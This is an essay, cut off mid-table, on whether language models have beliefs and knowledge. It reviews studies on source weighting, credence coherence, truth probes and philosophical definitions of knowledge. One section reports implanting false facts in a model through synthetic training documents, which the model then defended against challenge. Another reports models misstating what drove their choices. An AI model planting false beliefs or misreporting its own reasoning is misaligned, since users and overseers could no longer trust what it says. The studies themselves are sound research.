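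The best explanation may still be a poor bet. Suppose that one user in ten is upset, that 30% of upset users would write such a message, and that 3% of the others would, for whatever reason. (These figures are made up.) The credence that this user is upset should be

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 0.53.

Being upset is more likely than any one of the rival explanations, but only slightly more likely than all of them together. Van Fraassen raised a further objection in 1989, that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may not have been considered.

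People draw the same kind of conclusion about each other, and John Stuart Mill defended it by analogy. I know that pain makes me cry out, so when others cry out I infer that they are in pain. An assistant that has no feelings cannot start from its own case, but it can draw on text in which many people describe what they felt and what they wrote when they felt it. This testimony can supply the general link between mood and wording, which is all that inference to the best explanation needs.

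If the user adds "I'm furious", the assistant also has testimony about the user's mood. This makes habit a much less likely explanation, but the message could still be a tactic for getting the refund.

### How models weigh what they are told

Reductionists and anti-reductionists both expect a good hearer to treat sources differently, since reductionists want the hearer to have reasons for trusting a source and anti-reductionists want the hearer to notice reasons for distrusting it. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether language models do this with claims in their context.

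The wording of a report makes some difference. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was, before and after they received one new sentence. Jhang introduced this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In the paper's introductory example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. The formal tests covered 15 combinations of model and settings, with 120 or 240 scenes for each.

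Presenting the new sentence as learned moved average estimates 16 to 29 points out of 100 in the expected direction, depending on the configuration. Presenting it as hearsay moved them 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations. For instance, estimates from OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol moved 25 points on learned information and about 5 points less on hearsay.

Part of that drop came from estimates moving in the wrong direction rather than from simple discounting. With hearsay, the share of such estimates rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16% to 22% for the small model OLMo-2. An anonymous report may deserve little weight, but it is seldom a reason to believe the opposite. Jhang makes no claim about how large the updates should have been, because the scenes were labeled only for direction.

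Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. They built about 66,000 expressions from 3,462 facts and analysed 16 models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. After each expression, they asked the model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. The researchers excluded facts the model had got wrong beforehand.

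Models responded to some phrasings as a good hearer should. Appeals to an authority ("According to the World Factbook") persuaded them more than chance rankings would predict, while "might be" and "My brother believes" persuaded them less. Hearsay ("I've heard that") did not differ reliably from chance. But models were also persuaded more often when the claim came in a formal tone, as an emotional appeal or in the voice of an adult talking to a small child, none of which is evidence that the claim is true. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was persuasive too, though the model may have been answering within the supposition, as a person might.

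*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that the identity of a source had much less influence. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973, then asked again after telling the model that a particular news outlet gave some figure. The figure was either the true answer or a third, half, two or three times that. The 132 outlets were real, and their reliability, according to published ratings, varied separately from their popularity.

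Over nearly 670,000 trials, how much a model revised its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models hardly relied on either, though they relied on popularity about twice as much as on reliability. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed that a model should revise its answer more when the source is more reliable.

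Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether the models responded as they did because they had only the user's word for what the outlet said. They presented the figure to two of the models as something a web search had confirmed, or as a retrieved snippet, and the results were much the same. The models also had some idea of which outlets were reliable, but made little use of it until they were asked to rate an outlet before answering. Their ratings then correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, and their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings.

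These results fit the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found. Their models had to choose between two claims about things that do not exist, so they had little except the source to judge by. In the test with real outlets, the models could also use their own answers. Newer and larger models were better at keeping a correct answer when the outlet gave a wrong one. GPT-5, the newest in the test, did so in 92% of cases, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

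This weakness matters little for claim A, because historians and editors had assessed the witnesses long before anyone trained a model. But a model may be the first to assess a new claim, and then the weakness matters a good deal.

### When a user's word should outweigh stored information

A model is sometimes wrong to keep to a stored answer. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. It replied that she had not, and that he probably meant the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award she had shared in 2024. Earp then pasted in a sentence from that week's *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT said the newspaper was wrong and should print a correction. The Norwegian Nobel Committee had announced her prize in October 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

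The model's stored information about the Sakharov Prize was correct. Its mistake was to treat the lack of any record of a Nobel as evidence that there had been none. Sanford Goldberg has analysed reasoning of the form "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". This reasoning is good when one would in fact have heard. A model's training text should name the winner of the 2015 prize many times, so the absence of someone's name is strong evidence that they did not win. For a prize awarded after the cutoff, the text would lack the name whether or not the person had won, so its absence is not evidence either way.

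Once that silence is set aside, the user's word is strong evidence. Suppose the assistant should give Machado a 2% chance of winning based on what it knew at the cutoff, and that a user is 200 times as likely to ask why she won if she did win as if she did not. The question alone then raises the odds from 2:98 to 400:98, a credence of about 0.8. If the newspaper passage is also fifty times as likely to appear if she won, the credence rises above 0.99. These numbers are invented too, but no reasonable numbers would lead to anything like ChatGPT's certainty.

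ChatGPT's replies also fit van Fraassen's idea of a "bad lot", a set of candidate explanations that doesn't include the true one. ChatGPT attributed the question to a confusion between two prizes, and the article to a reporter's error. It left out the true explanation, that the prize was awarded after its training text ended.

A model should usually accept a user's word over its stored information when that information could not have included the fact and the user is in a position to know it. This applies when a user in Oslo says it is raining there, or when users describe their own mood. It does not apply when a user insists that Napoleon died in 1831 rather than 1821, because the training text covers his death thoroughly and goes back to independent witnesses, and the user has no better access to the event than anyone else.

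Facts that were settled at the cutoff but can change lie between these. A model that rejects "London is the capital of France" does well on the test that Du and colleagues built. Yet governments sometimes move their capitals, and a user who reports that one did so last month may be right. If developers train models to reject everything that contradicts what they have stored, the models will score better on false capitals but give more answers like the one about Machado. An assistant with a search tool can avoid this dilemma by looking the matter up. How far an assistant without one should rely on a user's claim also depends on what happens if the claim is false. It can safely discuss a prize that a user reports, but it should not send a payment to a new account just because a user says that the supplier changed banks yesterday.

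## Whether a language model has beliefs

Du and colleagues tested what persuades language models. Persuading a person means changing what they believe, but it is disputed whether a language model believes anything. If knowing something requires believing it, a model without beliefs does not know that Napoleon died on Saint Helena, no matter how well its training connects it to the people who watched him die. Radford, however, argued that people can know things they do not believe.

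A belief needs content, meaning it must be about something, such as Napoleon, and represent that thing as being a certain way. It also needs the right role in the believer's thinking, because people represent many things they do not believe, such as the plots of novels. Critics have argued that language models lack both.

### Whether a model's words are about anything

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone cannot supply content, and illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in place of the other. It manages small talk well, and when she describes a catapult for coconuts,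 it congratulates her on the idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the words, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation. On their account, the octopus's messages make sense only because the islander interprets them as meaningful.

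The bear example adds less to this argument than it seems to. Current assistants give reasonable advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could reply that the training text includes such advice. Useless advice from the octopus would not prove that its words mean nothing, since many people would do no better. The disagreement is about whether speakers need their own contact with things to talk about them.

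Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that a language model does not need to have observed something for its words to refer to it. They relied on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In an example of Saul Kripke's, someone who thinks only that Feynman was some physicist still refers to him when using his name, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. A model learned "Napoleon" from writers who belong to such a chain, so it may refer to Napoleon too. If ants left tracks in the shape of his name, the tracks would refer to nobody, because they would have no such history.

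This reply also removes the obstacle that Russell's principle created, because on Kripke's account a speaker can refer to someone without being acquainted with anything about them. But Kripke thought a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whoever the previous speaker meant. It is hard to say whether a model has such an intention, or something that serves the same function, without first deciding whether it has states like beliefs.

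In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offered an account of representation that does not require intention. They held that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it and some process has selected the state for doing so. Natural selection did this for animal vision, and training can do it for a model, for instance when raters reward correct answers and developers adjust the weights to favor them. On this account, a model's states have content because of what its training selected for. What training selected for also matters for whether those states play the role of beliefs.

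### Three accounts of belief

According to **representationalism**, which Jerry Fodor defended, people believe something if they have an internal representation with that content that they can use to reason and act. On this view, a model believes that Napoleon died on Saint Helena if its network contains a representation of this that shapes what the model writes. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does.

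According to **dispositionalism**, a belief is a pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella, tell others about the rain and be surprised to find the pavement dry. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version he calls superficialism, in which the mechanism that produces the pattern does not matter. A model that can only write has few ways to show such a pattern, though one that can also run programs or book flights has more.

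According to **interpretationism**, a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Daniel Dennett pointed out that people predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. He thought that any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs. Donald Davidson was more demanding, and held that we can make sense of a believer only if its beliefs are mostly true and consistent.

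In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that poses a problem for accounts of belief that rely on behaviour. Its programmers have stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say to it, so it converses as well as an adult. Most philosophers deny that the machine, now known as Blockhead, is intelligent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the idea that language models are Blockheads as a hypothesis to be refuted with evidence. They take it seriously because similar networks can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels. But they conclude that language models also combine patterns from their training text into new outputs. Stating the correct date of Napoleon's death is therefore weak evidence that a model believes it, because the model could be repeating the date from its training text. Relying on the date in a calculation nobody has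 published is better evidence.

### Predicting text and aiming at truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues grant that a model's states may represent the world but ask whether any of them are beliefs. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagination. Someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it, even if the belief gave them confidence in the kitchen.

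Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, sets a different standard. A network's internal states function correctly if they help it assign the right probabilities to the next word. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, a network that used it would be functioning correctly. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with no further training generally has no beliefs. It may carry information about the world, but snow with animal tracks in it also carries information about animals without knowing anything about them.

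Later training can change the standard that a model's internal states have to meet. When people rate answers for truthfulness and developers adjust the weights to favour the higher-rated ones, the internal states must also be true to meet the standard, and Hofweber and colleagues think they can then be beliefs. They suggest that a camera, or training text chosen because it is true, might have the same effect. Text that only happens to be true would not, because the standard depends on the purpose of the training.

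One difficulty is that raters reward answers they believe are true, and those answers may be false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the old worry that perception may show people only how things appear. But raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, so truth is at most one of several aims. Developers can get closer to truth in areas like arithmetic, where a program can check the sum of 36 and 59, but checking the date of Napoleon's death still depends on raters and reference books.

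Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to a related argument, that models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do so. A network might likewise track the truth because it helps predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that truth is the standard for a pretrained network's states. The standard matters for deciding whether a false answer shows that the assistant has made a mistake about the world or only that it has produced a false sentence. To predict what the assistant will say, we only need to know whether it tracks the truth.

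### The assistant as a played character

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that an assistant is best understood as a character that a model plays. The conversation opens with text describing a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that assistant would. On this view, the assistant believes that Napoleon died on Saint Helena in roughly the sense that Sherlock Holmes believes the butler is lying. A human actor also has their own beliefs, but Shanahan and his colleagues do not assume that the model has a self with its own opinions behind the character.

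They support this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can play without picking one. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the model generate its reply again, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

The case of Napoleon is different, because a model gives the same date for his death however often the user regenerates the answer. It will say that he is alive if someone asks it to play a courtier in 1820, but it can return to the correct date as soon as the game ends. Developers also train the assistant character into the weights, so the model plays it in nearly every conversation. A dispositionalist therefore has little reason to distinguish the character's tendencies from the model's. Shanahan's view is more convincing for a model's statements about its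 own thoughts and feelings than for its statements about history.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Bets are a poor way to measure a model's beliefs, because the model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. But researchers can record and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal marker of truth, meaning a state that separates the claims a model treats as true from those it treats as false and that affects what it writes. Researchers usually look for one with a **probe**, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for such a marker, each of which is a matter of degree.

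**Accuracy** means that the marker is right about settled matters that the model has had every chance to learn. Researchers test it by giving the model true and false sentences and comparing the probe's classifications with the facts. However, other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in such sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported accurate probes in 2023, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned to detect something other than truth.

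**Coherence** means that the marker follows logic and the rules of probability. If it indicates that the model strongly believes Paris is in France, it should also indicate strong disbelief in the negation, and it should stay the same when the claim is rephrased. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. But properties such as being believed by most Westerners may pass the test almost as well as truth does, so coherence is not enough either.

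**Uniformity** means that the same marker works for cities, numbers and people. Researchers test this by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that truth could correspond to different directions in a model's activations for affirmative and negative statements, even when both were about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, because better methods may find a common pattern where current ones find several.

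**Use** means that the model relies on the marker when it writes. To test this, researchers change the marker and see whether the output changes to match. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was using the marker. Most cases are harder to predict, because nobody fully understands how a model decides what to write. A model that aims to deceive would also use its true beliefs, but to write falsehoods.

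A representationalist can treat these standards as a test for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say only that if nothing in a model meets the standards, describing the model as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

### Whether a model's credences obey probability

Researchers can also test coherence from the outside, by asking a model questions. To do so they need a way to work out its credences. Language models assign probabilities to words, whereas a credence belongs to a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, *as(p)*, and all the ways it might disagree, *ds(p)*. The model's credence in p is then

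*cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))*.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.2 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.2 to evasions. The formula leaves out the evasions, so the model's credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The formula would fail for a model that lies, because it relies on the model's answers. It also measures only credence, and the lottery case suggests that even a very high credence may not amount to outright belief.

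If these numbers are credences and the model aims at truth, they should obey the rules of probability. James Joyce gave an argument for this in 1998 that applies to any believer. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it is raining in Oslo and 0.6 that it is not. We can measure the inaccuracy of these credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. If it is raining, the total is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, and if it is dry, 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, the totals would be 0.32 and 0.72, so the second pair is more accurate whether or not it is raining. Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate in every case.

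Language models have often failed tests of whether their probabilities are consistent. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-4's probabilities for a claim and its negation systematically failed to add up to 1. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni also tested whether models rate a more specific claim as less likely than a general one that includes it. They found that the models could not report credences that obeyed basic rules of probability.

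*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a more recent test of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The test measured how inconsistent a model's probabilities for claims and their negations were, with 0 being perfect. Qwen scored 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first word of its answer and 0.122 when it stated them in words. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, scored 0.064, but when it gave probabilities for three options that covered every possibility, their sum exceeded 1 by 0.14.

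People's probability judgments break the same rules, so incoherence of this kind does not show that models lack beliefs. The difference between Qwen's two scores is a bigger problem, because the weights were the same both times. If the model has credences, at least one of the two methods measures them badly. Hofweber and colleagues add that a model may be incoherent because it learned from people who contradict each other. In related experiments, they trained a model on text with a controlled amount of inconsistency, and its probabilities appeared to track that amount.

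### What a model's choices reveal

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for beliefs in the choices models make. In some problems, a model chose which of two drugs would give patients the better outcome over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and neither was better on all four. Other problems concerned public policies and software. The researchers used a model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then used those weights to predict its choices in 100 new problems.

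The predictions were right 80.4% of the time. A rule that gave every attribute equal weight was 11% less accurate, so the models weighted some attributes more heavily than others. But when asked which attribute had mattered most, they named the one with the largest weight only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 of the other mismatches, removing the attribute with the largest weight from the problem changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time.

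Freedman and Toni call this weak evidence of "superficial belief", in Schwitzgebel's sense. Because the models had a stated goal, the heavy weight they gave to safety can reflect a belief about what helps patients, although it sounds more like a preference. The models were fairly small and the problems artificial, but the results suggest that a model can act consistently on a priority and still misreport it. That is a reason for caution about claim E, which concerns carrying the one.

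### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and see how firmly it takes hold. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

- stating the claim as persuasively as possible in the model's instructions;
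- editing particular weights with a method called AlphaEdit; and
- training the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

The researchers then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Editing the weights did poorly, but both the instructions and the training documents worked well in most cases. The researchers also challenged the claim, either by telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue against it. Models that had only been given instructions often abandoned the claim, while models trained on the documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model.

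More reasoning made little difference. When a different model, trained to reason at length, was asked the cake question, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice and then chose 450°F. Training was less effective at instilling absurd claims. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule in physics problems, but it could identify the rule as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

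The probes gave a less clear result. An ordinary truth probe labelled most of the implanted claims true, including those that came only from instructions. By that measure, a model believed claims it gave up as soon as someone challenged it. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. It relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which might mean that the model was only supposing the claims to be true. But Slocum and colleagues note that the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have been detecting those words.

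Giving up a claim under pressure counts against belief only if the pressure brings no new evidence. An assistant can learn that it is raining in Oslo, or that a user is upset, only from its context. It should change its mind when a newer weather report arrives or the user says they were joking. The models in the experiment received mainly arguments and instructions to doubt themselves, so their changes of mind are better evidence that they never believed the claim.

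The cake claim is also a problem for anyone who says that a state formed by predicting text cannot be a belief. The researchers implanted the claim by training the model to predict text, and the model then relied on it and defended it much as it does ordinary facts. Anyone who denies that this is a belief because of how it arose must also deny that the model has beliefs about Napoleon's death, which it learned the same way. Hofweber and colleagues can avoid this problem because they hold that a model's beliefs remain subject to the same standard after it is changed from outside, as long as it still aims at truth. On their view, the model can believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and that belief is defective because it is false.

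### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

Some true facts seem to be present in a model but have little effect on what it says. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied such facts by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced it when shown the article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it without the article. Two questions followed the article's order, and two reversed it. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

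This use of "know" is narrower than the philosophical one because it concerns only correct answers, not justification. By this measure, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversed questions were also harder to answer, except in multiple-choice tests, where the model only had to recognise the answer.

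Models designed to reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but at most a fifth of those they had not stored. The questions did not need several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning text mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identified two ways this happens. Writing more text lets the model do more computation, whatever the text contains, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. But if the model invents a related fact, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

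The accounts of belief differ on whether a model believes a fact that it has stored but cannot recall. A representationalist who counts everything stored will say that it does, just as people still have a belief about a friend's name when the name is on the tip of their tongue. One who requires the representation to be available for reasoning will say that the model does not believe the fact while it cannot recall it. Either could also object that a model completing an article may only be reciting, like a child reciting a prayer in a language they do not speak.

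A dispositionalist would say that the model has some of the tendencies that go with the belief but lacks others. It can finish the article and may pick Oasis from a list, but it cannot name the band when asked. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing, and thinks it can be a mistake to insist on a yes or no answer. An interpretationist would ask which description best makes sense of everything the model does. If the model recognises the answer or recovers it with some reasoning, it is natural to say that it believes the fact but cannot bring it to mind. If it produces the answer only when given the original article, there is much less reason to say that it believes the fact.

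The more technical proposals also give different answers. A stored fact that never affects what a model writes fails Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But Hofweber and colleagues' proposed formula may give that fact a high credence, because the question "Is it the case that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" states the fact, and the model only has to answer yes.

These differences hardly matter for Napoleon's death, which a model can usually recall whether someone asks about the man, the island or the year. They matter more when an assistant says it has no idea which band first played at the Boardwalk. It may be right that it cannot name the band. But if it has stored the answer, then whether it really has no idea depends on which account of belief is correct.

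## What separates knowledge from a well-supported true belief

Suppose a model does believe that Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821. The belief is true and well supported, but so was Smith's belief about the man with ten coins in his pocket, which was not knowledge. Philosophers have proposed many accounts of what Smith lacked, and researchers have begun to test language models against some of them.

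### Five definitions and a platypus

Researchers often say a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) wanted a stricter standard, so in *Defining Knowledge* they turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a model must meet. They tested some of these conditions on the claim that platypuses are mammals, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

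| Definition, with the philosopher named | What a model needs in order to know a claim | Result for the platypus claim |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | It believes the claim, which is true, and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Fails |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | It believes the true claim, and people can find a rationale or source for the belief | Passes |
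| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | Its "knowledge bank" includes the claim | Not tested |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | It believes the true claim, and only the aim of truth led it to do so | Not tested |
| Useful prediction (J. L. Austin) | It probably has true beliefs about both the claim and the relevant things that follow from it | Passes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the first definition. It passed the second because, when asked to explain step by step, it listed warm blood, fur and milk and added that monotremes are a special group of mammals that lay eggs. It passed the last because almost no mammals lay eggs.

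The failure seems harsh, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generalisation like "dogs have four legs", which people say even though they know some dogs have three. The pass on justification seems lenient, because the model wrote its explanation on request and may have held the belief for some other reason, like Ingrid with her black cat. Fierro and colleagues also suggest tracing an answer to training text that states the claim, which would be better evidence of what the belief is based on.

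### Where the definitions depart from the philosophers

The condition named after Williamson differs most from what he wrote. Fierro and colleagues call his view relativist and say it makes truth relative to the agent. On their most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs. But Williamson (2000) says in *A State of Mind* that one knows only what is true, and he argues against relativism about truth in *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view*, the paper of his that they cite.

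Williamson denies that knowledge consists of true belief plus some further ingredient. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what must be added to being coloured to make something red without mentioning red. He thinks knowledge is similar. In his view, it is the most general factive mental state, meaning a state that a person can be in only towards truths, so anyone who sees or remembers that it rained also knows that it rained. Wright (2017), in *The Variability of Knows*, calls this view primitivism and links its popularity to the failure of attempts to repair the traditional definition after Gettier. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State* (2021) examines two ways critics attack the view, by looking for factive mental states that are not knowledge or that do not involve belief.

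Primitivism gives researchers no set of conditions for testing whether a model knows something, but one of Williamson's examples fits models well. A well-informed citizen who has not yet heard of Lincoln's assassination reasonably believes that Lincoln is President and that he himself knows this. The belief is now false, so he does not know it, and he has no way of telling that anything is wrong. An assistant without a search tool is in the same position regarding every official who has died since its training cutoff.

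The other conditions need smaller corrections. In 1981 Nozick dropped justification and required instead that a belief track the truth, so he did not define knowledge as justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues describe Gettier's paper as a challenge to Nozick, but it appeared eighteen years before Nozick's account. In the passage they quote, Sartwell requires a believer to have some related beliefs, whereas their condition requires belief in every logical consequence, a standard no mathematician meets. Austin's essay "Other Minds" is mostly about how people answer the question "How do you know?" and has little to do with prediction.

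Zagzebski holds that a believer knows something only if they reach the truth because of their intellectual virtue. In her example, a careful judge follows an impeccable procedure and convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence. Someone has secretly put the real killer in his place, so the judge sentences the right person by accident. The condition for models depends only on the truth of the belief and the motive behind it, so a judge like this would count as knowing.

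### What people say when asked who knows

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. In both groups, more people said that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Few respondents thought that only humans can know things, though some of those who disagreed may have been thinking of animals rather than models.

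The definition based on intellectual virtue was the most popular with philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. The "knowledge bank" definition did worst, with 84% of philosophers rejecting it. This isn't evidence against Williamson, because he would have rejected that definition too.

The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and research groups, and with about 53 philosophers, each one accounts for nearly two percentage points of that group's result. They were judging the models of 2024, and there does not seem to be a later survey of experts on the same question. Some of the gap between the groups may be unrelated to machines, since *Expert or Esoteric?* (Starmans and Friedman, 2020) reports that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from all other academics.

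The general public seems to care more about confidence than philosophers do. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 Americans whether a man called Steve knew scientific claims, such as the claim that an invented phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists. They varied whether the claim was true, how good Steve's grounds were and whether he was confident. Describing him as uncertain lowered the share of people who said he knew by about 42 percentage points. Making the claim true raised it by about 18 points, and changing his grounds shifted it by at most about 5. When Steve was confident, more than half of participants said he knew even false claims.

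The experiment was about a person, but if people judge assistants the same way, an assistant that sounds confident will seem to know things whether or not it does. Popular opinion would then be a poor guide to what a model lacks, which is a good reason to look at the conditions philosophers have proposed.

### Reasons the believer has available

According to **internalism** about justification, whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection. So two people with the same experiences, memories and thoughts are equally justified, even if everything one of them perceives is an illusion.

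Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that models have no justification because they have no mental states. They deny that models have beliefs for the same reason, so their argument leaves open what a model with beliefs would lack. If a model did have beliefs, some could support others. An assistant with a weather report in its context can cite the report as its reason for saying that it is raining in Oslo. It may be able to give no reason for the date of Napoleon's death except that historians agree on it.

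Alvin Goldman objected to internalism on the grounds that people often forget their sources. In his example, Sally once read in a newspaper's science section that broccoli is healthy. She still seems to know it, though she has forgotten where she learned it and can recall no other support for it. Internalists can reply that Sally has reason to trust her memory in general. That reply would apply to a language model only if the model had grounds for trusting its own recall, which depends on how well it can tell what it knows.

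Having a reason available is also different from responding to it properly. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how models' answers and confidence changed with the evidence they received. The models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but their responses were inconsistent when the evidence conflicted, and irrelevant evidence made them both less confident and less accurate. Irrelevant evidence is no reason to doubt an existing belief, so these models were not treating evidence as a fully rational believer would.

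### Reliable processes

In 1979, Goldman proposed **reliabilism**, which says that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. The believer need not be able to explain the process or even know that it exists, which explains why small children can know things. Despite their doubts about models, Krzanowski and Lipińska note that reliabilism makes it possible to attribute knowledge to animals and machines.

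The usual counterexample is Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the reading. He finds himself thinking it is 104 degrees, has no idea why, and doesn't check. The process is extremely reliable, yet Lehrer held that Mr Truetemp does not know the temperature.

A language model resembles Mr Truetemp because its developers gave it accurate dispositions that it did nothing to earn. But Mr Truetemp has no information about his device, while an assistant usually has plenty of text about how developers train language models and what kinds of questions they get right, so it need not treat its answers as thoughts with no explanation. The objection is stronger against a model that cannot use that information to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

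### The generality problem

Reliabilism has a second difficulty, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in detail in 1998. Every belief comes from many types of process at once, and they can differ in reliability. Suppose that a model gives the right date for 95% of famous events and 40% of obscure ones. (These figures are made up.) If the process is "answering questions about dates", its reliability depends on what people happen to ask:

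| Share of questions about famous events | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
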